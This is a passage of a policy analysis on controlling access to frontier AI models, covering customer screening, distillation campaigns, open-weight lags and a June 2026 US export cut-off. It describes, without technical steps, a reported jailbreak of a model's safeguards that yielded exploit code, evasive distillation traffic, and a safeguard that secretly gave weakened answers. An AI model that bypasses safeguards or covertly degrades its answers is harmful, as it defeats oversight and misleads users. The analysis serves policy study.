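Adding checks can change this a great deal, as the table shows. In the rows with several checks, the provider acts only on accounts that fail every check.

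| Screening | Hostile accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check on 1,000,000 accounts | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two independent checks | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| Three independent checks | 97 | 1 | 99% |
| Two checks, where the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 98 | 5,000 | 2% |
| One check on 1,000 applicants, of whom 20 are hostile | 20 | 10 | 67% |

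A second check helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two classifiers that read the same text will both tend to wrongly flag a penetration tester. A check of company records or a telephone call to the customer is more likely to correct the error, because it uses other information.

Screening also works much better on a group in which hostile users are more common. They may well be more common among applicants for a restricted cyber model, so a provider has good reason to concentrate its most careful checks on those applicants.

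A large AI company could have people review every flagged account, even though only about 1% of the flags are correct. If each account takes 15 minutes, 10,098 flags take about 2,500 hours, or roughly 15 months of one person's working time. If that many new flags came in every month, the company would need about 15 reviewers, which it could afford. The example is therefore a strong reason not to close accounts automatically over one flag, but it gives providers little reason to abandon screening.

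The detector may catch fewer than the assumed 99% of hostile accounts. A provider can measure its detector only on attackers it already knows about, and others may behave differently. If a careful group lowers the detection rate to 50%, the provider still gets the same 9,999 false alarms.

### Fable 5 and its false alarms

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers that responded to whole topics, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and so blocked many people with no harmful purpose. In the system card, Anthropic says it chose wide coverage over precision so that it could launch the model sooner. When a classifier blocked a request in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Through the API, a blocked request failed by default and the customer received a reason.

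Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback. That leaves up to 5% of sessions, and the share of users who were dangerous was probably much smaller. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

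The wide coverage brought some protection. After internal and external testing, Anthropic judged that its cybersecurity safeguards were extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break. In September, it reported that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 produced fewer false alarms than those on Fable 5 had at launch, although they were still more likely to intervene than those on Claude Opus 5.

A different safeguard caused a bigger dispute because users could not see it. When Fable 5 detected a request to help develop frontier language models, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. The original system card disclosed this in one paragraph of its 319 pages. According to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the methods it listed included prompt modification and steering vectors, which alter a model's internal activity. Suspected distillation, by contrast, led to a visible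 fallback from the start.

Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It wanted to avoid speeding up rival developers that might lack adequate safeguards. The Next Web (2026) describes the restrictions on Fable 5 as a way to keep Chinese laboratories out, but says the loudest complaints came from Anthropic's own side. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to leading models in an "under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power.

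Within two days, Anthropic apologised and said that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can be narrower, so it can be released quickly with very few false positives.

This is a trade-off, and Goldman reports that Anthropic warned of more false positives after the change. But users who don't know that a safeguard has affected them can't report a mistake, so outsiders had no way to test the claim that mistakes were rare. An honest researcher who didn't know an answer had been weakened might also have dropped a good idea or published a misleading measurement of what the model could do. After a refusal, the researcher would at least have known to look elsewhere.

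### What honest users pay

Stricter checks require customers to give up some privacy. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on identity documents or share them for marketing, but it will disclose them in response to valid legal demands. OpenAI doesn't automatically exempt its vetted security users from data storage. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes wider concern, including from the US Government Accountability Office, about identity data being concentrated in a few vendors. OpenAI also appears to use Persona, Anthropic's verification vendor, so one breach at Persona could expose customers of both companies.

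The evidence that OpenAI uses Persona comes from *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on the company's forum by a solo developer who had tried to verify an organisation with a Taiwanese identity card. The card was in Chinese and the account was in English, so the system reported a mismatch and locked. The developer then corrected the account to match a passport but could not try again. This single report doesn't show how common such failures are, but it illustrates a problem that mainly affects small and foreign users, since a large company can ask its sales contact for help. OpenAI says nobody can manually override a result, though it may offer retries or appeals. Anthropic offers several attempts and a form for requesting help.

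Access controls mostly harm legitimate defenders by delaying them. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic had no clear timeline for a standard scheme to give vetted users the less restricted Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic has since opened such routes. But a hospital's security team that waits three months for approval loses three months of any head start over attackers, who may meanwhile be using a stolen account or an open-weight model.

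Identity checks are easier to justify when they apply only to dangerous capabilities. If a provider demanded a passport from all 1,000,000 account holders in the earlier example, it would burden 999,900 innocent people to hinder 100 hostile ones, some of whom would pass the check anyway. Checking only the 1,000 who apply for a restricted model would spare almost everyone.

### How firmly companies commit to these checks

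Most of the rules described here are in terms of service and help pages, which a company can rewrite at any time. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, and some of the commitments in them involve customer checks. Anthropic, for example, lists controls on who may be exempt from its classifiers among the protections for models that might help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon.

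*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover risk management in general, so they don't measure how well a company knows its customers. They also assess written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice. Stelling and colleagues found the frameworks' wording so vague that outsiders often couldn't predict what a company would do or tell whether it had kept its word.

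California's SB-53 gives such commitments some legal force, with fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation. A government that relies on a company's customer checks would therefore do better to specify them itself than to assume the company will keep its current ones.

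## How long denial lasts when outputs can be copied and rival models downloaded

Even if a provider identified every customer correctly, denying a rival access to its model would hold the rival back only until it had a substitute. The rival might get one by distillation or by downloading an open-weight model.

### How one model learns from another

In distillation, a developer collects the replies of a strong model (the teacher) and trains a weaker one (the student) to produce similar replies. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a loss, which for each token is:

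loss = −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ

Here qᵢ is the probability the teacher gives to each possible next token, and pᵢ is the probability the student gives it. The loss is smallest when the two match. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), pointed out that the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers are also informative. Given a photograph of a car, an image model may assign a tiny probability to "lorry" and a far smaller one to "carrot", from which the student can learn that cars are more like lorries than carrots.

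An API customer usually sees only the token the teacher selected, so q in the formula is 1 for that token and 0 for the rest. The student learns less from each reply than it would from the teacher's full probabilities, but a copier can make up for this by collecting millions of replies.

A copier can also use the teacher model to grade answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, where the student model attempts a task many times and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A student trained this way need not imitate the teacher's wording and might find methods the teacher would not have used.

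How well distillation works depends on what the copier wants to reproduce. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from ChatGPT. People rated these models' replies about as highly as ChatGPT's. But the models closed little or none of the gap on abilities that the training data barely covered, and they copied ChatGPT's style much better than its factual accuracy.

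DeepSeek had more success in 2025, when it distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into smaller ones using about 800,000 examples. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with extensive reinforcement learning, instead of R1's examples, solved 47%. So distillation seems good at transferring a way of working, such as how to break down a problem or when to check a step, to a student that already has the background knowledge. It is worse at transferring facts, or skills missing from the examples.

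This is why copiers want the reasoning that providers hide. It also means safeguards on outputs offer some protection. If a classifier blocks every working exploit, the copier gets none to train on.

When the training ends, the copier has the student model's weights, and the provider can't get them back by closing the accounts that supplied the examples. The copier has gone from using a model to possessing one, which Shevlane's controls on reproduction were supposed to prevent.

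### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to TechInformed. Anthropic made more detailed accusations later that month and added to them in June and September.

| Accused developer | Period or date of disclosure | Accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed 23 February | Part of about 24,000 | Over 150,000 |
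| Moonshot AI | Disclosed 23 February | Part of about 24,000 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed 23 February | Part of about 24,000 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | About 25,000 | Over 28.8 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 5,380 | Over 23 million |

The Alibaba figures come from a letter to two senators, which Kundu describes in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*. They average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which an ordinary programmer could easily exceed. The campaign would also have been cheap, since 28.8 million replies of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $1.2 million at Mythos 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens. The actual cost may have been lower, because the accounts presumably used cheaper public models, or higher, because programming exchanges can be much longer.

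Anthropic said it had traced the February campaigns partly by matching technical data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and to the timing of MiniMax's product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company that moves this fast can start training on a model's outputs almost as soon as the public can use the model.

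In September, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had secretly passed requests from users of its Kimi chatbot to Claude, presented the replies as its own and trained on them, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Moonshot allegedly relayed nearly 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One user, whom Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked about a person tracked across hundreds of surveillance cameras. If the allegations are true, Moonshot's copying exposed Chinese users' secrets to an American company. Anthropic also alleged that another developer, SenseTime, had bought transcripts of Claude's replies from data vendors, which would allow it to copy the model without opening an account.

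None of the companies has publicly answered the details in these reports. China's embassy called the American government's version of the charge "pure slander" in April, according to PC Gamer. In September a spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed it as an attack on AI development in China.

Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is ordinary practice, and developers often use it to make cheaper versions of their own large models. Anthropic objects that these companies used fraudulent accounts and broke its terms and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) noted in February that people disagree about where standard industry practice ends and theft begins.

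### Washington's response

In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, took up the accusations in a memo. He argued that copying let foreign developers release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In the memo, the White House promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate and develop best practices with them, Security Management reports. Lawfare welcomed the quick response but found these steps underwhelming. The State Department then sent a cable abroad that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

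In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reports. The agencies described traffic that switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one. They thought the campaigns had gone on "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them.

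The agencies also suggested that providers subtly alter their replies to suspected copiers without telling them. This could be effective because a copier would have to work out which of its millions of replies to discard. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. In June, Anthropic had abandoned hidden limits of this kind on AI research after its users protested.

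So far this response consists mostly of warnings and advice. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, notes that current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, so preventing it is mostly left to companies. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that their record against misuse is mixed. They must weigh prevention against making their products easy to use.

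### How much the copying contributed

The American agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models. They also argued that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it took. The accounts, routes and volumes they describe are good evidence of extensive copying, but they don't show how much it improved the models.

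Just Security points out that outsiders can't easily measure how much copying helps, and that the benefit probably varies with the ability the copier wants and the model it is training. A proper test would train the same model twice, once with the copied replies and once without, and only the accused companies have what they need to run it. DeepSeek's experiment with R1 is similar, but the teacher model's reasoning was fully visible, which Claude's is not.

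If the 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba averaged 1,000 tokens, they contained about 29 billion tokens, perhaps a thousandth of the text that a large model learns from in its first stage of training. But copied replies are much more useful in the later stages, where a model learns to reason and use tools. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites an estimate that these later stages took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026. If Chinese developers are also shifting their computing toward the later stages, distillation has become more valuable to them.

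The case against DeepSeek is weaker on these numbers. Its 150,000 exchanges with Claude are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to distil R1, though the agencies accuse it of copying Gemini, GPT and Grok as well.

Anthropic is also an interested party. It supports controls on chip exports, and it used the February findings to argue that Chinese progress does not show that those controls have failed. Its reasons were that much of the progress came from American models and that copying on this scale requires advanced chips. The point about chips is reasonable, since a developer still has to train the student model. But nobody outside these companies can confirm that copying accounts for much of the progress. Stopping it entirely might add a month or a year to China's lag.

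### Estimates of the lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Recent estimates range from about four months (Epoch AI) to about eight. The CAISI figures in the table come from National Law Review, and the rest are from AISI.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | 70 short cyber tasks |
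| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | Simulated network attacks |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | 70 short cyber tasks |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months | Simulated network attack |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months | Distance from the frontier |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | Overall capability |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the testers measured. Both models did better on short tasks than on long attacks, where a model must follow a plan through many steps. AISI is less confident in its results on long attacks because it has few simulations, and a model may stall in one through lack of either hacking skill or persistence.

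The testers also count time differently. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models AISI matched it to on short tasks. Opus 4.6 came out in February and GLM-5.2 four months later, in June, so CAISI may have counted its six-month gap to the date of its assessment rather than to GLM-5.2's release. A difference of a month or two between estimates therefore means little. AISI's comparison over time is more informative because it used similar tests throughout. AISI found that open models trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025 and by four to seven months in 2026.

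All these estimates are retrospective, because they match today's best open model to an older closed one. A government that restricts a model needs to know how long open developers will take to match it, which could be much longer if the model is an unusually large advance. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April.

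### What Kimi K3 could do

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was an early test of this. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
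| Average steps in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards exploiting each one. The last stage is full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 reached that stage on none of the 41 flaws. It might still be able to do so occasionally, since a model with a 7% chance of success on each flaw would fail all 41 about one time in 20, but it was clearly far behind the closed models.

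Kimi K3 came much closer to the best American models on the simulated network. Its average of 17 steps was just above that of Opus 4.6, which puts it about five months behind. A customer who lost access to the best American models in July and switched to Kimi K3 would have kept some ability to attack a weakly defended network but almost none to write a complete browser exploit.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on exploits. Safeguards limit what a copier can collect, which would fit that explanation, but the poor results could also come from a shortage of computing power or of exploit examples from other sources.

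The test had important limits. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone. The American models also ran with their safeguards off, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The open model may therefore already be more useful than the American ones to an attacker without special approval.

Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. Woodward and Rogoyski give the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, so a small group would probably rent the model from a company that hosts it. If that company refused, the group could go to another, because Moonshot's licence allows third parties to run the model.

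Price is unlikely to put anyone off. AISI estimated that a long attack run costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.6.

### When a few months matter

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why a lead can last even though every capability spreads. As chips and algorithms improve, more developers can afford to train a model of a given ability (the "access effect"), but the richest developers also get a better model for their money (the "performance effect"). So the leaders tend to reach dangerous capabilities first, and others follow.

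If followers caught up only because better algorithms made training cheaper, they would be further behind than they seem to be. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on training and a follower can afford $100 million. If better algorithms halve the cost of a given ability every eight months, the follower could afford to match the leader's present model after about 27 months. The measured lags are much shorter. Cheaper chips, published research and distillation may all be helping the followers, or the tests may make them look closer than they are.

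The access effect matters most where danger begins at a fixed level of ability. Once an open model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, denying that person a better hosted model achieves very little. The delay before that point still helps if governments use it, for example to tighten checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA.

The performance effect matters more in a contest. If the length of task that models can handle doubled every six months, a side that stayed six months behind would always be limited to tasks half as long as its rival's, even though each denial lasted only six months. Defenders with the better model could keep finding flaws that their attackers' model missed.

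A lead of a few months gives maintainers time to patch some serious flaws, but not all of them. At the pace of repair that Glasswing members had seen by late May, maintainers would have fixed about 31% of the serious flaws after four months, 48% after seven and 53% after eight. Doubling the speed of repair would help more than extending a four-month lead to eight, because faster repair would also help with flaws that attackers find for themselves.

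A state weapons programme that takes five years is much less sensitive to a six-month delay, because its scientists can do other work in the meantime.

Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. There probably isn't a single answer, since a hospital that installs updates every week needs a much shorter lead than a ministry that takes a year to install them.

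### China's draft controls on weights

The supply of open-weight models depends heavily on Chinese companies. National Law Review reports that Chinese models handle about 61% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many developers' models. It also reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have passed one billion downloads. Beijing may now restrict the most capable Chinese models.

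On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those whose export China bans or restricts. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model meets any one of three conditions, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026):

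- its training used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic in computing;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

The limit on computation would have no immediate effect. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the largest released Chinese models used about a fifth of the limit. Only four models, including Kimi K3, exceed the limit of two trillion parameters, but Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. A developer could avoid this limit by keeping a model just below two trillion parameters. The ranking condition is harder to avoid, because it counts specialised abilities, use and training efficiency as well as overall performance, and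 the draft doesn't specify whose rankings apply.

The ministries have not yet adopted these limits. Comments closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as proposals. But a duty to register exports of the listed technologies has applied since 16 October, even to exports already under way. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm JT&N, says the duty covers licensing model weights to foreigners, and that registering informs the government but is not the same as getting a licence.

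The draft's effect on developers that want to publish new weights is unclear. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, so nobody needs China's permission to keep using Kimi K3, but new weights are not public until the developer releases them. The commerce ministry has said that open-source technology may qualify for automatic authorisation, but it has not published the full conditions. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. It also notes that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

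If Beijing approved open releases automatically, the rules would mainly give it a record of them. If it withheld approval for the strongest models, the open-weight lag would grow by a month every month until developers elsewhere caught up. American restrictions on access would then last longer, because excluded customers would have weaker alternatives. Companies and governments that rely on Chinese weights as protection against an American cut-off would be worse off. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam (2026) expects uncertainty for Indian businesses in particular.

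The draft does not restrict the use of Chinese models through an API, but running a covered model on foreign infrastructure would count as an export. This gives Chinese developers a reason to sell access and keep their weights at home. Foreign customers could still use the models, but Beijing could have developers refuse them service or monitor their use. A government that had counted on downloading each new model would have to rely on the last one whose weights were released.

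## What the cut-off of June 2026 showed

China's draft rules would give the Chinese government a say in who can run Chinese models abroad. In June 2026 the United States went further and cut foreigners off from two American models that were already in use. The cut-off lasted less than three weeks and shut out Americans too. The clearest concessions the US government won came from Anthropic rather than from a foreign government.

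### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On the same day, it gave a small number of Project Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart, for defensive work. Some reports confuse Mythos 5 with Claude Mythos Preview, the earlier model that Glasswing members had been using since April.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States and including Anthropic's own staff, from accessing either model without a licence. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Chatham House's *The US government’s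 latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) dates the shutdown to 13 June, but Anthropic announced it on the 12th.

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners". The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, according to the terms quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Four days later Lutnick lifted the remaining controls. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

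| Date | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | General public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals | None | None |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts trusted partners | None | Approved American organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | None | Approved American organisations |
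| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | General public | Approved American organisations |

Fable 5 was therefore on sale for about three days and unavailable for the next 19. Glasswing's international partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over when these partners could have access.

### Two accounts of the reason

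The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, gave the government's account the day after the order. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei had refused, and the government had then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. He added that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's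 "recklessness". According to the same article, Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock Mythos's full cyber abilities through Fable 5.

Anthropic's side disputes almost all of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes without giving details, and that it had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

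If those results are right, the bypass gave an attacker no extra help with the flaws in the report, because the attacker could have used another model. But officials feared that it would release the rest of Mythos's abilities, and a test on a handful of flaws can't show whether it would. Anthropic says that it deliberately sets its filters to block some harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the bypass only unblocked requests within that margin. The detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the result, though it says that CAISI, the government's own testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government also lifted the order after Anthropic trained a new filter against the reported behaviour, which suggests that the problem was fairly narrow.

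Other motives may have played a part. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this suspicion when they discussed the bypass. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) described personality differences that helped turn the dispute into a hasty order. One official told Axios that Fable 5 had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks.

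A ban on foreigners is an odd remedy for any of these problems, because a bypass works just as well for an American criminal, and a Chinese group using a false identity would not have declared its nationality. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* gives a more convincing explanation, which is that the government wanted to stop Fable 5 for everyone, including American customers, and chose export controls because it knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down. Nobody outside the administration can confirm this, but it fits the official's remark about locking the model down.

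### Little sign of an adversary's loss

Public accounts of the order don't identify an adversary that had been relying on either model. Any hostile group with access to the newest Claude models lost it for up to 19 days, but kept any access it had to Anthropic's other models, which the company left running.

The shutdown may have mattered little to a copier. Anthropic later accused Moonshot of running a copying campaign from May to July, a period that includes the entire shutdown. If the accusation is true, the order did not end the campaign, though it would have kept Moonshot from copying the two newest models for a time.

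The nineteen-day shutdown was also short compared with the lead that the order was meant to protect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* cites three months as the lowest estimate of China's lag, about five times as long. The delay could still have been useful if agencies used it to protect their own systems, but it is unclear how much of that work they finished by 1 July.

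### Defenders lost access as well

At least for its first two weeks, the order worked against the aim of giving defenders a head start, because it took Mythos 5 away from the organisations that were using it to find flaws. More than 120 security specialists signed an open letter against the order, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. AI Village, a group of security researchers that helped draft the letter, accepts in *On Fable and Export Controls* that states have a right to regulate AI companies but asks for a more grounded and transparent process. Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom Anthropic had privately shared the Amazon research, concluded that the controls "harm US cybersecurity", according to CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on relations with Europe.

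The practical loss is harder to establish. Clubic says that about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries lost Mythos 5, but most had probably been using the April preview, since Mythos 5 was three days old and had gone to only a few partners. The order did not name the preview, and Anthropic said that its other models would stay available. Many defenders may therefore have lost an upgrade but kept a tool nearly as good. Some evidence suggests a greater loss. Chatham House reports that Anthropic had offered Mythos to the European Union in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later.

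Defenders also had many known flaws left to fix, since maintainers had patched only a small share of those that Glasswing members had found by late May. Two weeks without new discoveries from Mythos 5 probably delayed few of those repairs. A team using either model to write and test repairs would have lost more.

From 26 June to 1 July, the policy resembled the defenders-first approach. Approved organisations could use Mythos 5, while the public could use neither model. But every approved organisation was American, so hospitals and power companies in allied countries, which run much of the same software, still had no access.

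The cut-off probably did little direct harm to ordinary customers, who had had Fable 5 for three days at most and could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. Programmers were still affected after the model came back, because of its new filter. The filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic says it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

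### What allies said and what they did

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in France within days of the order. President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier AI, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). He warned that American AI companies could lose value if Washington switched off access, and promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation failed. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told the other leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models.

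Politicians outside government quickly took up the theme. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) records calls for AI sovereignty from two more French politicians, Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella, and from Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. These four disagree about much else, so the demand for European AI now has support across much of the political spectrum.

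At the summit, several delegations discussed a "trusted partner" status with Lutnick. Diplomats told Reuters that the status could apply to companies as well as countries and would strengthen allies' cyber defences against China. Clubic says the summit ended without an agreement, and that Washington rejected a separate request for a bilateral exemption. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued for cooperation led by the United States, which would also protect their foreign sales.

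Allies regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, but the reported terms of the settlement concern Anthropic's obligations to the American government. They include no promise to foreign customers that their access won't be cut off again. Even a formal status might not have helped allies much, unless it limited Washington's power to withdraw it.

Rival developers could use the order to promote their own models. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, said at the summit that dependence on a few American companies harmed allies' economic resilience and sovereignty. An article from the American Enterprise Institute warned that a Chinese developer had released a model in June that might match Mythos in cybersecurity. If that model was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released that month, later government tests do not support the comparison, because they placed it well behind the best closed models.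 Z.ai must also have trained it before the order, so the model itself was not a response, although the timing of its release suited the company.

Speeches and budget promises don't show that anyone has switched. Nor does the Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, which is a single figure for one service, with no comparison from before 12 June. A better test would compare how foreign and American customers' spending on Anthropic's models changed after July. Both groups lost Fable 5, but foreign customers have more reason to fear another order, so a lasting gap between the two groups' spending changes would be evidence of lost trust.

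### What Washington gained from Anthropic

Anthropic made several commitments to the government as the controls were lifted. It will give designated agencies expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the agencies can test both before release. It will also lend staff to the government's evaluators, provide computing power for their research and tell officials quickly about serious bypasses of the safeguards. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Lutnick's letter of 30 June also records that Anthropic agreed to work on "protocols and standards" for future models.

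Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years, and says that the list combines existing work with new proposals. Still, the order evidently gave the government a strong bargaining position, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and could not easily leave its best product switched off.

### Whether the order was justified

Officials had to decide on 12 June without knowing how serious the bypass was. The best argument for acting is that a mistaken shutdown can be reversed, whereas a successful attack on a bank or power grid may not be. A simple condition helps to show when this argument works:

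p × f × H > C

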